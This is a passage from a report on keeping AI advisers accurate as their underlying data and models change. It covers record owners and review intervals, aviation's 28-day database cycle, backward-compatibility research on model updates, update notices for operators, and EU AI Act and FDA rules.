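Withdrawal stops the harm at once but also ends the benefit. Michigan's pause of its sepsis alerts in April 2020 shows that a hospital can withdraw a model quickly, but not whether its patients were better off. The plant could withdraw only the advice on housing bolts. If the adviser refused those questions and sent mechanics to the maker's sheet, it would answer 26 fewer questions in every 1,000 and avoid 18 of its 20 errors. This is a sensible first step while the contractor works on a lasting repair. The evidence for these four responses comes from different models in different settings, so it isn't enough to rank them.

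### Giving records an owner and an expiry date

Reference data need a different kind of upkeep, because someone has to correct the records themselves. A plant could combine several controls.

| Control | At the plant | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named engineer receives the maker's notices and corrects the torque page | The engineer leaves and nobody takes over |
| Review date | The page falls due for comparison with the maker's current sheet | The reviewer renews the date without looking |
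| Link between databases | A change in the parts list puts every page about the old housing on hold | A team keeps its notes in a tool with no link |
| Visible source date | The adviser shows when someone last confirmed the figure | The date shown is that of a spelling correction |
| Block | The adviser gives no torque from an overdue page | So many pages are overdue that staff demand a way round it |

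The search step can apply some of these controls before a mechanic sees anything. It could exclude superseded and overdue pages, then rank the rest by similarity to the question.

How often to review a record depends on how fast such records change. Let a review cost $c$, let records become false at a rate $\lambda$ per year, and let a false record cost $\ell$ for each year it stays in use. If the interval $T$ between reviews is short compared with $1/\lambda$, the yearly cost per record is about $c/T + \lambda \ell T/2$, which is lowest when

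$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda \ell}}$$

Suppose a review costs 50 dollars and a false record costs 2,000 dollars a year. Records that change at a rate of 1% a year then need a review about every 27 months, while those that change at 21% a year need one about every six months. Reviewing every record annually would waste effort on the first group and leave the second out of date for too long.

Blocking is the strongest of these controls and the most disruptive. If 300 of 1,000 jobs depended on overdue pages, blocking them all would stop nearly a third of the plant's maintenance. A better rule would block jobs that rely on an overdue torque setting but only show a warning for an overdue paint colour. Lifting a block should also require fresh evidence. A warning that a senior person can dismiss may not stop an urgent action, as CNN's account of the Minab strike suggests.

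### Aviation's 28-day cycle

Airliners carry a navigation database of routes, radio beacons, runways and approach procedures. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets common dates, 28 days apart, for countries to put planned changes to this information into effect. Countries aim to get the details to users at least 28 days in advance. Data companies prepare the next edition, airlines load it, and the crew can check its start and end dates on a cockpit screen before departure.

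The strength of this system is that changes are held back until the database includes them. If a country moves an approach path, the new path and the new edition take effect on the same day. Without that coordination, even a monthly update would leave the average change missing from the database for two weeks. The pump plant could do the same by keeping the first aluminium pump in the storeroom until someone had corrected the torque page.

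If a runway closes between database updates, the authorities issue a separate notice to pilots, but the onboard database still shows the runway as open. Crews therefore have to read the notices as well. Terrain and obstacle databases have their own update schedules, so a current date on one database doesn't mean that everything on the screen is current.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's model equipment lists allow an airliner to depart with an expired navigation database under certain conditions. The crew must check the navigation points against current charts, and must tune and identify the radios for the approach by hand. The charts show what has changed since the database expired, but they come from the same national authorities as the database, so they may repeat an error in the original survey.

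An entry can therefore have a current date and still be wrong. The cycle also depends on authorities that control both the change and its timing, so it would not work in fields that track diseases or enemy forces.

### Updates that cause new mistakes

Correcting a system can also harm the people who have learned to work with it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and she accepts those errors.

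In an online game that tested the idea, workers decided whether objects were defective. An AI assistant called Marvin gave advice that was right 80% of the time. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and working out the answer without Marvin earned nothing. Marvin's errors followed a pattern, such as mistakes on blue squares, that workers could learn from the results.

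Halfway through the 150 rounds, some workers received a version of Marvin that was 85% accurate. When the update only removed errors, the workers and Marvin together did better. When it also introduced errors in new places, they did worse than with the old version, because the workers had to learn a new pattern of errors.

A worker who knows exactly when the old Marvin is wrong earns 320 cents per 100 rounds, from 80 correct acceptances. If the new version's 15 errors per 100 rounds all fall where the old one was right, a worker who keeps to the old rule accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and earns $65 \times 4 - 15 \times 16 = 20$ cents. Accepting everything would earn 100 cents. This is an extreme case, and the game's heavy penalty for wrong answers increases the loss, but it shows how a more accurate adviser can lead to more costly mistakes.

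Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility by the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one also gets right:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both models get right}}{\text{cases that the old model gets right}}$$

In the extreme case above, $C$ is 65/80, or 81%. $C$ can be far lower for real models. When Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 examples to predict hospital deaths and another on 5,000, the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but $C$ was only 40%. They propose penalizing the new model during training for errors that the old model did not make. Up to a point, this improved compatibility with little loss of performance.

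When data has gone out of date, this measure helps only if the test cases have current answers. If the contractor calculated $C$ on old work orders, every answer that changed from 60 to 40 would count as a new error, and the penalty would push the adviser back towards 60.

*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues, 2023) later found a similar problem in text classifiers. Retraining them on updated data made some previously correct answers wrong. Blending the old and new models' parameters reduced these errors while keeping the gain in accuracy. But if the old answers were wrong, blending might bring some of them back.

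*MUSCLE* (2024) reports that updates to language models also turn right answers into wrong ones, in more than 60% of cases in the worst comparison. These reversals were more common when the new model was only slightly better overall. For tasks such as summarising, a slightly lower score counts as a reversal, so the rates there are less alarming. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that reversals are most likely when an update introduces new categories. A new type of housing requires such an update.

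Another difficulty for hospitals is that doctors use different thresholds for acting on the same risk score. If a patient's score rises from 12% to 18%, a surgeon who operates only below 15% might decide not to operate, while one who operates below 20% still would. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023) therefore argues for a measure that uses the risk estimates directly, without a fixed threshold.

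### Telling operators what changed

People are poor at noticing updates on their own. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked 252 online participants to match historical portraits using face recognition. Each person completed eight searches, and the software switched at random between a 2017 model and a much better 2021 model. After each search, participants said whether the model had changed since the previous search.

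Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 49% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. They said it had changed in 57% of answers when it had, and in 62% when it had not. The older model returned an average of 378 candidates and the newer one 20, but this difference did not significantly help participants tell the models apart. They were new to the software and usually had a different portrait each time, so a mechanic who asks the same question every week might do better.

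Telling operators only that a system has changed may not help them judge how much to trust it. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), which summarises earlier experiments, reports that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse. It also cites evidence that telling people about an update can help restore trust after failures, though this is useful only if the update worked.

Details about an AI's performance seem to help more. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), 225 participants worked on tasks in three fields, and some read descriptions of how well the AI performed on particular kinds of case. The descriptions helped people correct the AI's failures and rely on it where it was more accurate than they were. The studies did not test update notices, but the same information would have warned Bansal's doctor about her elderly patients.

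For the pump adviser, a good notice would say that the torque for aluminium housings is now 40 newton-metres, that the figure for steel is still 60, and that the adviser gave the wrong figure for aluminium between two stated dates. Mechanics need the dates to find and inspect the bolts they have already over-tightened. The notice would also give anyone who remembers 60 a reason not to override the corrected advice.

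### Safety analyses that go out of date

Companies in hazardous industries use human-reliability analysis to estimate how often people will make mistakes in critical tasks. Many methods start with a standard error probability for a type of task and adjust it for conditions such as training and the quality of the display. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that an analysis becomes "quickly outdated" if the AI system learns and changes. Operators may also slowly stop supervising the system, even though the analysis assumes they still do.

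The rate of mistakes caused by advice is the adviser's error rate multiplied by the share of wrong answers that mechanics follow. If 0.2% of answers are wrong and mechanics follow 80% of those, advice causes a mistake in 0.16% of jobs. If those figures rise to 2% and 90%, it causes a mistake in 1.8% of jobs, about eleven times as many. An analysis from the year of installation would still show 0.16%. This can happen as easily with a frozen model as with one that learns, because the pumps have changed. The plant should therefore repeat the analysis after a major update, a change of equipment or a clear drop in how often mechanics check the advice.

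Vatn and Myklebust (2026), in *Human factors in the age of AI*, note that designers of rule-based systems could test with users until the product was ready, but that testing has no clear end point when developers keep retraining the system. They want users and developers to work together for as long as the system is in use.

### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the companies that provide high-risk AI systems and on the organisations that use them, which it calls deployers. Three of its articles are most directly relevant to outdated advice.

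| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 14, human oversight | Providers, in the design | Let the people in charge understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output |
| 26, deployers | Organisations that use the system | Assign competent people with the authority to oversee it, monitor its operation, and suspend it if it presents a serious risk |
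| 72, post-market monitoring | Providers | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life |

If a high-risk system keeps learning in use, Article 15 also requires its provider to limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into the system's future inputs. This duty is relevant to the adviser's work orders.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

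In 2022, the United States Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI devices, the manufacturer uses this plan to describe the changes it intends to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The manufacturer should also explain how it will tell users about updates, so that the device doesn't change without their knowledge.

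An approved plan makes it easier for a manufacturer to update its model, but the plan alone doesn't require an update when medicine changes, even if the model has gone unchanged for years.

The EU duties also have gaps. Article 14 calls for awareness of automation bias, but awareness is weak protection, as the Berlin life-support experiment showed with students who had received only a warning. Article 26 requires deployers to ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. But it sets no maximum age for records, and a company could dispute whether an internal wiki counts as input data.

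Many of the tools discussed here also fall outside the high-risk rules. An assistant that helps engineers change a shopping website would not normally count as high-risk, and the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Even where the rules apply, companies will have little detailed guidance on human factors. Vatn and Myklebust find no human factors standards written for modern AI systems, and say the next edition of IEC 61508, a leading standard for industrial safety systems, will cover the subject only briefly and mostly by implication.
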